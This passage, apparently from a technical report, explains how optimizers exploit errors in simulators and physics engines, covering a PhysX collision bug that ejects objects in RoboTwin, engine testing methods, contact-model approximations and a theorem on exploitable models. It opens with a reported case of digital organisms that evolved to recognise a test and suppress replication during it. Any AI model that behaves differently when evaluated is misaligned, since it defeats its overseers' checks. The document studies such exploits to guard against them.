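Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to replicate faster. The system ran each mutant through a separate test and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test by its fixed inputs and stop replicating during it. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed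 the test and replicated faster afterward. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

*Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes making the search for exploits part of training a learned simulator. The training is a game in which an adversary looks for errors that would lead to unrealistically high scores, and the simulator learns to correct them.

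### What a repair costs and whether it lasts

The main reply to this view is that people have to repair simulators, and the right repair depends on the kind of error. *Physical AI* advises engineers to identify the source of a mismatch before changing anything, because different sources need different remedies. For errors in motion, it suggests sending the same commands to the simulator and the real machine and comparing the responses.

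The fixes can differ greatly in the effort and computation they require. Correcting the reversed sign in the ball simulation means changing one character, adds nothing to the running time and works for every floor. Reducing the numerical error by shortening the step from 2 ms to 0.1 ms takes 20 times as many steps, although switching to semi-implicit Euler instead adds almost no computation. Replacing the fish's water model with one that computes the flow would require far more computation. Maloney and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a single controller this way took hours of simulation.

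Randomization also has a drawback, because a controller that has to handle a wide range of floors may walk more cautiously than the real floor requires. Designers could also require a controller to succeed in several physics engines, so that it could not rely on a bug in only one. But Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that parameters fitted to a real robot in one simulator may not carry over to another, because engines implement the physics differently. Repeating the work for each engine can take extensive engineering, so teams tend to stay with one.

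Repairs to coding errors tend to last longer than repairs to modeling approximations, but not always. The jumpers' bug was a good candidate for a lasting repair because conservation of momentum determines what should happen when two parts of a body collide, at any speed and angle. Punch's colleagues had no comparable rule for every arrangement of carbon atoms that a search might try. They could exclude an absurd result after seeing it, but this left the rest of the model unchanged. Box surfing also came from a modeling choice, but one that a programmer could change in a few lines, by letting agents push only while they touch the ground. How long a repair lasts seems to depend less on whether anyone made a coding mistake than on whether someone can state the correct behavior for everything the optimizer might try.

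Even a perfectly accurate simulator becomes wrong if the real system changes and the simulator is not updated. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* notes that temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling gradually alter a particle accelerator. Engineers can measure the machine again and update the simulator's parameters, or train the controller on a range of values wide enough to include the drift.

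## How many coding errors remain in the physics engines now in use

Testing and proof can in principle remove coding errors, but nobody has counted how many remain in the physics engines that robotics researchers use. Bug lists can't provide a total because they leave out errors that nobody has found. The evidence comes from people who traced strange motions to their causes, from automated tests and from bug reports. Errors do survive in widely used simulators, including at least one that the engine's developers had already corrected.

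### A can thrown out of a basket

Robotics researchers use simulated benchmarks to compare policies, the trained programs that choose a robot's actions. A benchmark runs each policy on a fixed set of tasks and reports the share of attempts, or episodes, that succeed. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the simulator caused some of the failures.

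One task in the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0 is to put a can in a basket. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put the can inside and let go. In one 4-millisecond time step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure. The simulated can weighs 10 grams, so it gained about 2.4 joules from nothing, enough to throw it more than 20 m into the air.

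The team wrote SimuGuard to find such events. It records the simulation at every step and flags any object that touches something and then moves away faster than gravity or the robot could have moved it. Five engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events on the can task to be physically implausible. Ejections were most common in five tasks that involve thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures included an ejection. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact location of every object, sometimes failed in the same way.

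An ejection might occur in an episode that would have failed anyway, so the team needed to repeat the episode with only one thing changed to find out whether the ejection mattered. PhysX, the engine that RoboTwin uses, cannot exactly restore a saved state once bodies are touching, because the saved state omits information about earlier contacts. SimuGuard instead rebuilds the scene from its random seed and repeats every recorded motor command from the first step. In replays of 96 failed episodes, 2.42 million steps in all, every recorded number matched the original.

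The team then replayed the episodes with ejections, using the same motor commands but limiting the speed at which PhysX could push the object out of an overlap to 1 m/s. The limit applied only to that object, from 0.1 seconds before the ejection to 0.2 seconds after it. Of the 40 failures, 21 became successes. Of the 19 episodes in which LingBot-VA had succeeded despite an ejection, 10 became failures. The error sometimes helped the policy, because an ejected can may land back in the basket. The same limit changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an ejection.

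### One constant in the collision code

PhysX represents the can and the basket as collections of convex pieces, which have no dents or holes. An algorithm called GJK searches for the closest points of two pieces. It uses the set of all differences between a point in one piece and a point in the other, because the distance from this set to the origin equals the distance between the pieces. Within this set, GJK forms a simple figure, such as a line segment or a triangle, and replaces its corners step by step to bring it closer to the origin.

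A triangle with almost no area makes the arithmetic unreliable, so the code falls back to a line segment if a triangle with corners a, b and c satisfies

|ab × ac|² ≤ ε.

The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area. In PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, ε is 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and lengths are in meters. This ε is a standard measure of relative rounding error in single-precision arithmetic, but the code compares it with a quantity that depends on the triangle's size. For a right triangle with two sides of length L, the left side is L⁴, so the code rejects every such triangle with L less than about 1.9 cm. If lengths were in centimeters, the same test would reject only those with L less than 0.2 mm.

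The small pieces that make up a thin basket wall often produce triangles below the limit. Zhou and colleagues traced what happens next:

1. GJK rejects a usable triangle, stops making progress and returns points that are not the closest ones.
2. The code leaves GJK by a route that skips the check on whether the pieces are near enough to touch.
3. The next stage uses the wrong points to choose a face of one piece, and the chosen face points away from the other piece.
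4. PhysX measures the separation from that face, so it reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap.

In the episode described above, PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 mm between pieces that were 21 mm apart. The median reported overlap over 99 ejections on the can task was 21.5 mm. PhysX tries to remove the whole overlap in one 4-millisecond step, and moving 21.5 mm in that time requires a speed of 5.4 m/s.

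PhysX 5.4.0 uses 2⁻⁴⁶ instead, which reduces the limit for the same kind of triangle from 1.9 cm to about 0.35 mm. To test this change, the team ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions, including 20 false contacts and four real ones. They also changed only that constant in a copy of RoboTwin's simulation library and ran new episodes.

| | Threshold 2⁻²³ | Threshold 2⁻⁴⁶ |
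|---|---|---|
| False contacts reported, of 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Real contacts reported, of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Scripted can demonstrations with an ejection, of 60 | 18 | 1 |
| LingBot-VA successes on the five tasks, of 100 | 89 | 98 |
| LingBot-VA episodes with an ejection, of 100 | 12 | 0 |
| HyVLA successes on the five tasks, of 300 | 269 | 290 |
| HyVLA episodes with an ejection, of 300 | 40 | 1 |

The successes in the table come from new episodes rather than exact replays, because the threshold also affects ordinary contacts while the robot is grasping the can. Replays with the new constant drifted from the recordings thousands of steps before the ejection. Chance therefore accounts for some of the rise from 89 to 98. Of the 83 scenes that LingBot-VA attempted in both versions, it succeeded only with the repair in eight and only without it in two. If the repair made no difference, a split at least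 that uneven would still occur about one time in nine. The near disappearance of ejections and the larger sample from HyVLA, a second policy, are stronger evidence that the repair helps.

The false contact is an implementation bug by the definition used so far. GJK is supposed to find the closest points, and no sensible tolerance would turn a 2 cm gap into an overlap of almost 3 cm. A shorter time step would not fix the bug, though it could be mistaken for numerical error because the threshold guards against rounding. If PhysX still removed the overlap in one step, a 1-millisecond step would throw the can out four times as fast.

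These errors mostly hurt the policies. The study evaluated policies after training and gives no sign that any of them had learned to cause ejections, so it is evidence that errors survive, but not that an optimizer exploited them. The errors could still mislead researchers. In the released version, HyVLA scored highest of five policies but came fourth in tests on a real robot. With the repair, the simulated ranking matched the real one except for a tie for first place. The real tests had only 30 attempts per policy, so a few different outcomes could have changed the real ranking.

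### How fast an engine separates overlapping bodies

An ejection also requires the engine to push overlapping bodies apart quickly, which PhysX does by design. It removes an overlap within one step unless that would exceed a maximum speed that the user can set. Its documentation warns that bodies that overlap at the start may separate violently and recommends lowering this maximum. A reviewer who compared the code with the documentation would therefore not report the fast separation as a bug.

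Zhou and colleagues compared engines by placing the can in the basket, with no robot present, in 300 positions, nearly all with a real overlap. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 16.5 ms |
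| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, stiffer contacts | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 10.6 ms |

MuJoCo separates overlapping objects more gently by default because its contacts act like springs and remove the overlap over several steps. In a separate test, the team pushed the can 20 mm into the floor of the basket. The can left at 4.20 m/s in PhysX, 1.05 m/s in MuJoCo and 1.02 m/s in Bullet, a third engine. When the team strengthened Bullet's error correction, the speed there rose to 10.22 m/s. The speed depends at least as much on the settings as on the engine.

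Repairing the threshold does not change how PhysX treats a real overlap. In a standard test scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one and the two overlap by 32 mm. With either threshold, PhysX throws the light cube out at 63 m/s, nearly five times the speed a body could reach by falling from the highest point in the scene. An optimizer that could drop heavy objects on light ones might discover this launch, and correcting the collision code would not prevent it.

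When the team kept the 1 m/s limit on separation speed in place for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate on another basket task fell from 90% to 50%. The limit suppresses ejections, but it also changes contacts that the policy depends on.

### Faults that the repair does not cover

SimuGuard found other problems in four more benchmarks. PhysX's separate collision code for graphics processors also reports contacts that do not exist. These errors do not involve the threshold, and the team has not found their cause. MuJoCo produced far fewer ejections, and none faster than 1.6 m/s in episodes with a policy. In one case, MuJoCo reported that a mug and a part of a microwave oven overlapped by 243 mm, while its own distance function gave 1.4 mm.

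Some of the problems were in the scenes. In LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects partly inside the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s. The objects come to rest before the policy acts, so this hardly affects the scores.

A person needs to check SimuGuard's flags, particularly outside RoboTwin. On two of the other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flagged episodes contained a real error. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, 80 of LingBot-VA's 2,060 episodes contained an ejection. That 4% average might not matter much when comparing policies, but an optimizer could learn to cause an ejection every time if ejections increased its reward.

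### Testing engines against physical laws

Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, searched for errors more systematically. They tested four engines that compute gradients as well as motion: Google's Brax, Nvidia's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. A gradient tells an optimizer how the outcome would change if the starting state changed slightly. The method of manufactured solutions compares a program with a known answer, but Xiao and colleagues had none for these scenes, so they used two general rules:

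- Two clearly different starting states should not lead to almost the same final state.
- If the tester shifts the starting state slightly and then uses the engine's gradients to bring the two final states back together, the difference between them should shrink to almost zero.

They ran 10,000 inputs in each of eight settings, which included bouncing balls, a robot arm and a soft jumping body. In total 5,932 inputs, or about 7%, broke a rule. This is not a count of bugs, because many inputs can trigger the same one. Xiao and colleagues also list 341 of the failures as possible false alarms. By the time they published, they had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. They describe one from each engine:

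- Taichi's compiler translated a command correctly for motion but incorrectly for gradients.
- Warp sometimes returned gradients of zero after reusing stored programs on the graphics processor.
- Nimble applied the impulses of a collision twice when several objects collided at once.
- Brax looked for contact only at the end of each time step, although bodies can touch at any moment during it.

The first three are coding errors. The fourth looks more like numerical error, although Xiao and colleagues list it as a bug. An engine that correctly followed a specification to check once per step would have the same problem, and shorter steps would reduce it. Brax's developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

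The search favored inputs far from those that had already passed. This found 13% to 195% more failures, with the largest gains in ball scenes where some errors appeared only when several objects collided at once. An optimizer maximizing a score could also reach such rare conditions, but a developer testing a few ordinary scenes would probably miss them.

A test based on a physical law can tell a bug from an approximation only if the specified equations obey that law. Most engines compute a collision between two free bodies by applying equal and opposite impulses. These equations conserve momentum, so a change in total momentum larger than rounding error indicates a bug. Overlap between solid bodies does not necessarily indicate a bug, because MuJoCo's soft contacts allow it by design. The floor that pulls on a departing ball would also fail a sensible physical test, even though its code is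 correct.

Whether a test finds a bug also depends on which conservation law it checks. Xiao and colleagues write that Nimble's double impulses doubled the system's total momentum. But if the extra impulses were also equal and opposite, momentum would not change and a momentum test would miss the bug. An energy test would find it, because two equal balls that meet head-on at 1 m/s and should rebound at 1 m/s would each rebound at 3 m/s, with nine times the energy.

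The first of the two rules can even fail a correct program and pass a faulty one. Suppose the ball in the earlier example is glued to its springy floor. With correct damping, the difference between any two motions shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 in two seconds, so two clearly different starts end in almost the same state and the program breaks the rule. If the sign of the damping is reversed, the difference grows by the same factor and the program passes. Xiao and colleagues apply the rule only to systems without friction and set its thresholds by hand for each scene, partly to avoid false alarms, but real robots have both friction and damping.

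### What bug reports add

*An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collected 885 bugs from 80 robot software projects. Of these bugs, 230 concerned simulation. The largest group, with 168 bugs, is labeled "physical-feature modeling incompleteness". The researchers attributed 147 of the 168 to ordinary programming causes, such as assigning a wrong value or misusing a library function, although the label suggests approximations. An effect missing from a simulation can be a coding error if the developers meant to include it.

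The survey includes only reported bugs, in areas ranging from navigation to user interfaces, so it cannot give an error rate for physics engines. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 500 video clips of physics failures, mostly from games. It sorts the clips by what a viewer can see, and 40% showed violations of gravity, such as a police car hovering above a street. A coding error, a wrong setting or a misplaced object could make a car hover, so the video alone does not reveal the cause.

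More detailed evidence comes from Gymnasium, a widely used collection of reinforcement learning environments, each of which combines a simulated body with a task and a reward. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* announces several corrections. In one walking robot, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Some environments also gave a reward at every step for being "healthy", which roughly means upright, even when the robot was not. If the episode continued after a fall, a policy could keep collecting this reward. A perfect physics engine would not have prevented either error, because one was in the scene and the other in the reward.

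Several reports concern missing contacts. The GitHub discussion *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* describes two environments where contact forces read zero after an upgrade to MuJoCo 2.0, although the robots still stood on the ground. The rewards in these environments normally include a penalty for large contact forces, so hard impacts were no longer penalized. In a later GitHub discussion, a user found that collisions in one environment had stopped working from MuJoCo 3.0.0 onward. According to a participant, the engine's developers blamed the environment's model and not their own code.

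Another fault was clearly in the engine. MuJoCo detects contact using a collision mesh's convex hull, a simplified outline of the mesh. According to its changelog, it failed to compute the hull if the user had allowed the mesh to collide only with specified partners.

Faults in resetting the simulation could let one episode affect the next. An older MuJoCo changelog, copied by the package database Safety CLI, includes a reset function that failed to clear one of the solver's fields. The field appears to hold only a statistic, so the leftover value probably did not affect any motion. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for a related package include a correction for a different kind of error, in a list that named one coordinate of a walking robot twice and left out another.

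None of these corrections involves a reversed sign. A sign error in damping would be easier to notice, because the simulated bodies would visibly speed up. Unequal friction on a robot's feet might only make it favor one leg, which a researcher could easily mistake for an odd gait the policy had learned.

### Why such errors last

People may be more likely to look for a coding error when a result surprises them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants analyzed data from a fictional teaching program, in which 99 stood for a missing test score, as the documentation explained. Anyone who overlooked this and treated 99 as a real score got a wrong estimate of the program's effect. Random assignment determined whether the first wrong estimate was positive, as earlier studies had led the applicants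 to expect, or negative.

The main analysis covered 788 applicants who had shown that they could run a basic regression. Only 7.8% of those whose error would give the expected result noticed it on the first question. Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raised this share by about 1.4 percentage points, or almost a fifth, but the evidence for the increase is weak. Their planned comparison gave 1.0 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the larger figure relies on a second comparison that they added later. The evidence is much clearer that about nine in ten applicants missed a documented problem whichever result they saw.

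The applicants were analyzing data, not debugging a simulator, but the ejected cans fit the pattern. Researchers expect an imperfect policy to fail sometimes, so a failed placement gives them little reason to suspect the engine. Video does not help much either. Zhou and colleagues point out that the ejection is too brief for the camera to catch, so a viewer sees the can fly off but not the cause. A modest exploit might get even less scrutiny, because it raises a score that developers hoped would rise.

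Correcting an error in the engine does not correct the copies already in use. The documentation of PhysX 5.4.1 dates from 2024, so the smaller threshold has been available for about two years. RoboTwin gets PhysX through the simulation package SAPIEN, whose releases 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 still contain version 5.3.1. A researcher who installed either release would get the old threshold without choosing it.

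Maintainers also have reasons to delay corrections. During the discussion of the environment with missing collisions, one person noted that version 5 was already in a preliminary release and that people might have started using it. A correction can make new scores incomparable with old ones, even where nobody had noticed a problem. The new threshold changed the details of ordinary grasps in RoboTwin, although LingBot-VA's results on 39 other tasks barely changed, from 721 successes in 780 episodes to 719.

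### Running a policy in a second engine

An easy way to check for exploits is to train a policy in one engine and run it in another. A policy that depends on PhysX's false contacts will probably fail in MuJoCo, which has different collision code. The check does not require knowing about the bug in advance.

Comparing engines cannot identify a bug by itself, because correct engines also give different results. Xiao and colleagues decided against such comparisons for this reason. In the test with overlapping cans, PhysX threw the can in 91% of positions and MuJoCo in 5%, mainly because the two engines are designed to remove overlaps differently. A policy can also fail in a second engine just because that engine's contacts are softer.

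Comparing two implementations of the same model is more informative. Zhou and colleagues compared the GPU and CPU versions of PhysX on a test tube that flew out of a rack in the RoboDojo benchmark. They saved the state one step before the ejection and continued the simulation from it with each version. The GPU version computed a contact 13 mm deep, and the tube left at 2.6 m/s. In the CPU version, the tube and rack did not overlap, and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s for the next 20 steps. Since both versions are supposed to compute the same contacts, the difference points to a fault in the GPU version.

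Agreement between engines is also weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 students separately wrote a program from the same specification, and each version was run on a million test inputs. The programs were good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Some parts of the problem were difficult, and different people made mistakes on them.

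Some inputs are also difficult for more than one physics engine. Both versions of PhysX reported false contacts at thin walls, although the causes differ. Engines also share algorithms, such as GJK, and may share data. In the test with the can and basket, PhysX and MuJoCo used the same 22 convex pieces for the can and the same 54 for the basket. A mistake in dividing up the basket would have affected both engines, as would a shared physical simplification, such as treating the can as perfectly rigid.

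An exploit, however, passes the check only if both engines make errors that raise its score during the same motion, which is a stricter condition than both failing on the same input. A second engine should therefore catch most exploits that rely on one engine's bugs, provided the developers do not use it too often. If they run thousands of candidate policies in both engines and keep whichever does best, this selection will favor policies that exploit errors the two engines share.

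## What optimizers exploit in models that are implemented correctly

Even a simulator without coding errors responds a little differently from the real system, and the robotic fish's flutter relied on one of these differences. According to a theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), if the optimizer can choose from a large enough range of policies, almost any such difference will make some policy score higher in the simulator than a policy that is better in reality.

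### Two policies in the wrong order

The theorem concerns models that give, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A policy earns a reward at every step, and its value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Let J be a policy's value in the real system and J′ its value in the simulator. The two systems are exploitable if there are policies A and B for which

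J(A) > J(B) and J′(B) > J′(A).

B looks better in the simulator, but A works better in reality.

A model can be very inaccurate without being exploitable in this sense. The hot rod from the code-verification example cools at a rate of π²/L² in the model, where L is its length, and π²/L² + 1 in reality. For a rod of length 10, the cooling time (one divided by the rate) is 10.1 in the model and 0.91 in reality. But a longer rod stays warm longer in both, so an optimizer that picks the longest rod makes the right choice.

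Suppose the score subtracts 0.1 per unit of length for the cost of material. A rod of length 3 then scores 0.61 in the model and 0.18 in reality, while a rod of length 10 scores 9.13 in the model and −0.09 in reality. An optimizer using the model would therefore choose a rod that scores lower in reality than the short one.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes every small variation on at least one of its policies. On such a set, two different models are always exploitable unless one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies in the same order.

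The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies on either side of that change form a reversed pair. Otherwise, the two values always rise and fall together. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, agreement in one small region extends to all policies. The two models then rank every policy identically, which is the second exception.

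The result applies equally to coding errors and approximations. It also holds if the optimizer considers only policies close to the best one, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. It does not cover a choice among ten finished controllers, because a finite list contains no small variations. Some finite lists are safe with every possible model, but no one knows a general rule for recognizing them.

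### The safe horizon

Most engineers would accept a reversal that loses very little reward, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version of exploitability that ignores small reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if A beats B by more than ε in one and B beats A by more than ε in the other. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The simulator's error, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event at the next step.

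How far ahead the policy looks depends on the discount factor γ, which multiplies the reward at each further step. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps.

A two-action example reaches this limit. A robot earns 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterward. In reality, one action is safe and the other makes the robot fall with probability 0.01 at each step, but the simulator swaps the two. With a horizon of 11, always choosing the safe action is worth 11, and always choosing the risky one is worth 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10. A policy optimized in the simulator always chooses the risky action, so the loss is exactly 1.

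With a horizon of 100, the safe action is worth 100 and the risky one about 50, so the same 1% error now causes a loss of half the achievable reward. To keep the loss from any reversal below 1% of the achievable reward over 1,000 steps, δ would have to be about 0.00001.

These are worst cases, and the theorem does not predict the size of the loss for a particular simulator. The paper works through several small examples with a horizon of 10. In one, δ was 0.14 and the formula allowed reversals of up to 5.58, but the two models put the tested policies in the same order. In two others, the model with the smaller error allowed the larger loss. The largest actual reversal was 4.35 when δ was 0.64, and 0.66 when δ was 0.81.

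The theorem also does not show that an optimizer will find a reversed pair, or that the policy it selects will be bad. The simulator may reverse two mediocre policies and still rank the best one first. Reversals also exist among policies whose real values are within some small margin of the best, but choosing the worse of two such policies loses no more real value than that margin.

The formula is of little use for most physics engines. They are deterministic, so each state and action leads to a single next state. If the simulator puts a robot's foot a hundredth of a millimeter from its true position, the two models give completely different probabilities to the exact next state, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions. Whether an error matters for a real robot depends on the physics that the simulator leaves out,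 and robotics engines leave out the most when they model contact between bodies.

### The ideal laws of rigid contact

No robotics engine simulates the atoms in two touching surfaces. As Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explain, practical contact models reproduce only what contact does, which is to stop surfaces from passing through each other and to remove energy when they slide. For perfectly rigid bodies, the usual laws are:

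- Bodies do not overlap.
- A contact can push but not pull, and it exerts no force on bodies that are apart or separating.
- Friction is at most μ times the normal force, the force pressing the surfaces together. This is Coulomb's law, and μ is the friction coefficient.
- While a contact slides, friction is at its maximum and points directly against the sliding. This is the maximum dissipation principle.

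Engineers call the first two together the Signorini condition.

The laws of contact and friction are hard to solve. Each contact may stick, slide or separate, depending on the forces that the solver is trying to find. Ten contacts allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. The laws can be written as a single mathematical problem, but because it is not convex, a solver may get stuck in a false minimum or fail to converge, and several sets of forces may satisfy the laws. Many engines therefore change the laws slightly to make the problem easier.

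Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, compared the main choices:

| Approach | Used in | Law it relaxes | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction pyramid | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART | Friction equal in all directions and directly against the sliding | Sliding bodies veer to one side |
| Convex relaxation | MuJoCo, Drake | No force on separating bodies | Sliding bodies lift off slightly |
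| RaiSim's method | RaiSim | Friction directly against the sliding | Bodies slide too fast |
| Full laws | Some newer solvers | None | The solver may not converge |

The possible friction forces at a contact fill a circle of radius μ times the normal force. Engines in the first row replace the circle with a square, which limits the force separately along two axes. At the corners of the square, friction is 41% stronger than the correct maximum. Under the maximum dissipation principle, the force tends to land on a corner, so friction often points diagonally even when the body slides in another direction. An optimizer could give a robot extra grip by making it push along a diagonal.

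### What MuJoCo's soft convex model changes

The convex relaxation leaves out one term. To apply the full laws, a solver adds an upward component of μ times the sliding speed to the contact velocity before testing it. *Kamino* (2026), which describes a simulator for graphics processors, keeps this term, so that friction does not cause a sliding contact to separate. Without it the problem becomes convex, but a sliding contact now satisfies

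(normal force) × (separation speed − μ × sliding speed) = 0.

If the contact carries any force, the body must therefore move away from the surface at μ times the sliding speed. Once the gap reaches μ × (sliding speed) × (time step), the body stops rising and slides above the surface, which still exerts force on it. Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a 1 kg cube with μ = 0.4, dragged by a force that grew from 0 to 20 N in one second. Under the ideal laws, the cube reaches about 6.5 m/s. With a 1-millisecond step, the gap at that speed is 2.6 mm. It would be far smaller at the speeds at which robot feet usually slip.

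MuJoCo also makes contacts soft. This helps when the contact laws do not determine the forces. For example, a table's four legs can share its weight in many ways that all give the same motion. Softness selects one of these solutions and makes it easier to compute. Le Lidec and colleagues argue that the amount of softness MuJoCo uses is a numerical trick with no physical justification. The softness affects friction as well as the normal force, so an object that should stay still can creep.

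A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. In Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, the acceleration at a MuJoCo contact is approximately a weighted average. The response of a spring and damper has weight d, which is close to 1, and the acceleration without any contact has weight 1 − d. Suppose friction follows the same rule without the spring. A block on a slope of angle θ then creeps downhill at

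(1 − d)/d × g·sin θ / b,

where g is the acceleration of gravity and b the damping. For a slope of 20 degrees, d = 0.95 and b = 45 per second, the speed is about 4 mm/s. A real block with enough friction would stay where it was.

The two artifacts respond differently to a shorter time step. The gap under a sliding body is proportional to the time step, so it behaves like numerical error, although the developers chose the relaxation deliberately. Creep is a modeling approximation whose formula does not contain the time step, so a policy that used it to move an object would pass a test with shorter steps.

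### Comparisons with the ideal laws

Le Lidec and colleagues wrote their own implementations of the methods in a single framework, so that other differences between the engines would not affect the comparison. They calculated how the energy of a cube sliding to a stop should fall. The convex method made the cube bounce, and the cube's energy clearly differed from the calculated values. RaiSim's method came closer but removed too little energy, and a solver for the full laws nearly matched the calculation.

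When the team stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1-gram cube, solvers that treat one contact at a time did not converge, even with the full laws instead of a relaxation. Solvers that treat all contacts together performed much better.

The team also simulated Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, walking under a controller that repeatedly replans its motion. On flat ground with μ = 0.9, the choice of contact model hardly affected the walking speed. On slippery ground with μ = 0.3 and bumps of about 10 cm, the speeds under the convex method and RaiSim's method differed significantly from those under the full laws. The solver for the full laws also sometimes stopped before converging.

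The relaxations differ from the full laws mainly during sliding. Feet mostly stick on the flat ground and often slide on the slippery ground. Someone who tests a simulator with an ordinary walk may see almost no error, but an optimizer will make the robot slide more if that raises the score.

### Comparisons with real impacts

A simulator can match the ideal laws and still differ from real objects, which are never perfectly rigid. Acosta and colleagues used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They fitted the stiffness, damping and friction separately for Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, then simulated each toss in all three engines from the same starting state. The friction coefficient measured in a tilt test was 0.18.

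| Engine | Average position error, % of cube width | Average rotation error | Fitted friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |

The engines reproduced most tosses well. Shortening the time step below the 0.7 milliseconds used in the tests did not improve any engine's predictions, so the remaining errors probably come from the contact models. The best-fitting friction coefficient was about half the measured value in Drake and twice the measured value in Bullet. These values probably compensate for other errors, as the tuned damping of the bouncing ball did.

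The cube bounced too little in Drake and Bullet. This usually made little difference, but sometimes the simulated cube slid to a stop on one face when the real cube bounced and settled on a different face. Impacts in MuJoCo lasted longer and had lower peak forces.

The number of ideal laws an engine relaxes did not predict its accuracy. Bullet, with linearized friction, did better than MuJoCo. Drake did best with a springy contact law, which differs from the convex method in Le Lidec and colleagues' comparison.

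Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They compared only the 50 milliseconds around each impact, to limit the effect of errors in the robot model. This time MuJoCo had the lower error (30.0, against 38.0 for Drake), although the two engines used slightly different models of Cassie. Both predicted the vertical motion of the pelvis well. The largest errors came when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet and the simulated pelvis twisted too far. Both simulators represented contact as separate points, which can't individually resist twisting the way the contact area of a real foot can. A robot in such a model can pivot on a single point without friction, so a search for fast turns might favor pivoting.

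Acosta and colleagues conclude that the engines can be suitable for designing and checking controllers. Their evidence supports this for motions like those they recorded, which nobody had selected because they scored well in a simulator.

### Pushing without touching

Some planners deliberately use an even less realistic contact law. Before a robot's hand touches a box, small changes in the hand's path do not move the box, so the gradient is zero and a planner that follows gradients has no direction in which to improve.

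Li and Chou (2026), in *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, describe a common solution called smoothing. For rigid contact without friction, force times gap is always zero, because one of the two must be zero. Smoothing replaces the zero with a small positive number κ, so that

force = κ / gap.

With κ = 0.0001 newton-meters, a hand 1 cm from the box pushes it with 0.01 N, and a hand 1 mm away pushes it with 0.1 N. This force gives the planner a gradient toward the box, but it also allows plans in which the hand moves the box without touching it. According to Li and Chou, plans made this way often fail because the hand loses contact too early.

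*Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region* (2025) illustrates two problems with a ball that pushes a box along a line. In the first, the smoothed force would push the box past its goal even if the ball stayed still, so the planner moves the ball backward to weaken the force. In the second, the planner uses a linear approximation of the smoothed force law, in which moving the ball away from the box pulls the box along. The planner therefore tries to pull the box. A constraint that forbids pulling forces prevents this, much as setting negative forces to zero in the springy floor example stops the floor from pulling on the ball.

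The older *Tuning-Free Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization* (2020) uses forces at a distance only temporarily. They help the planner find where contact would be useful, and the program then adjusts a penalty on them until it finds a motion that completes the task with physical forces alone. This is easier than dealing with most exploits because the designers added the unphysical force and can measure how much of it a plan uses. Li and Chou instead calculate limits on the error that smoothing introduces and plan within those limits.

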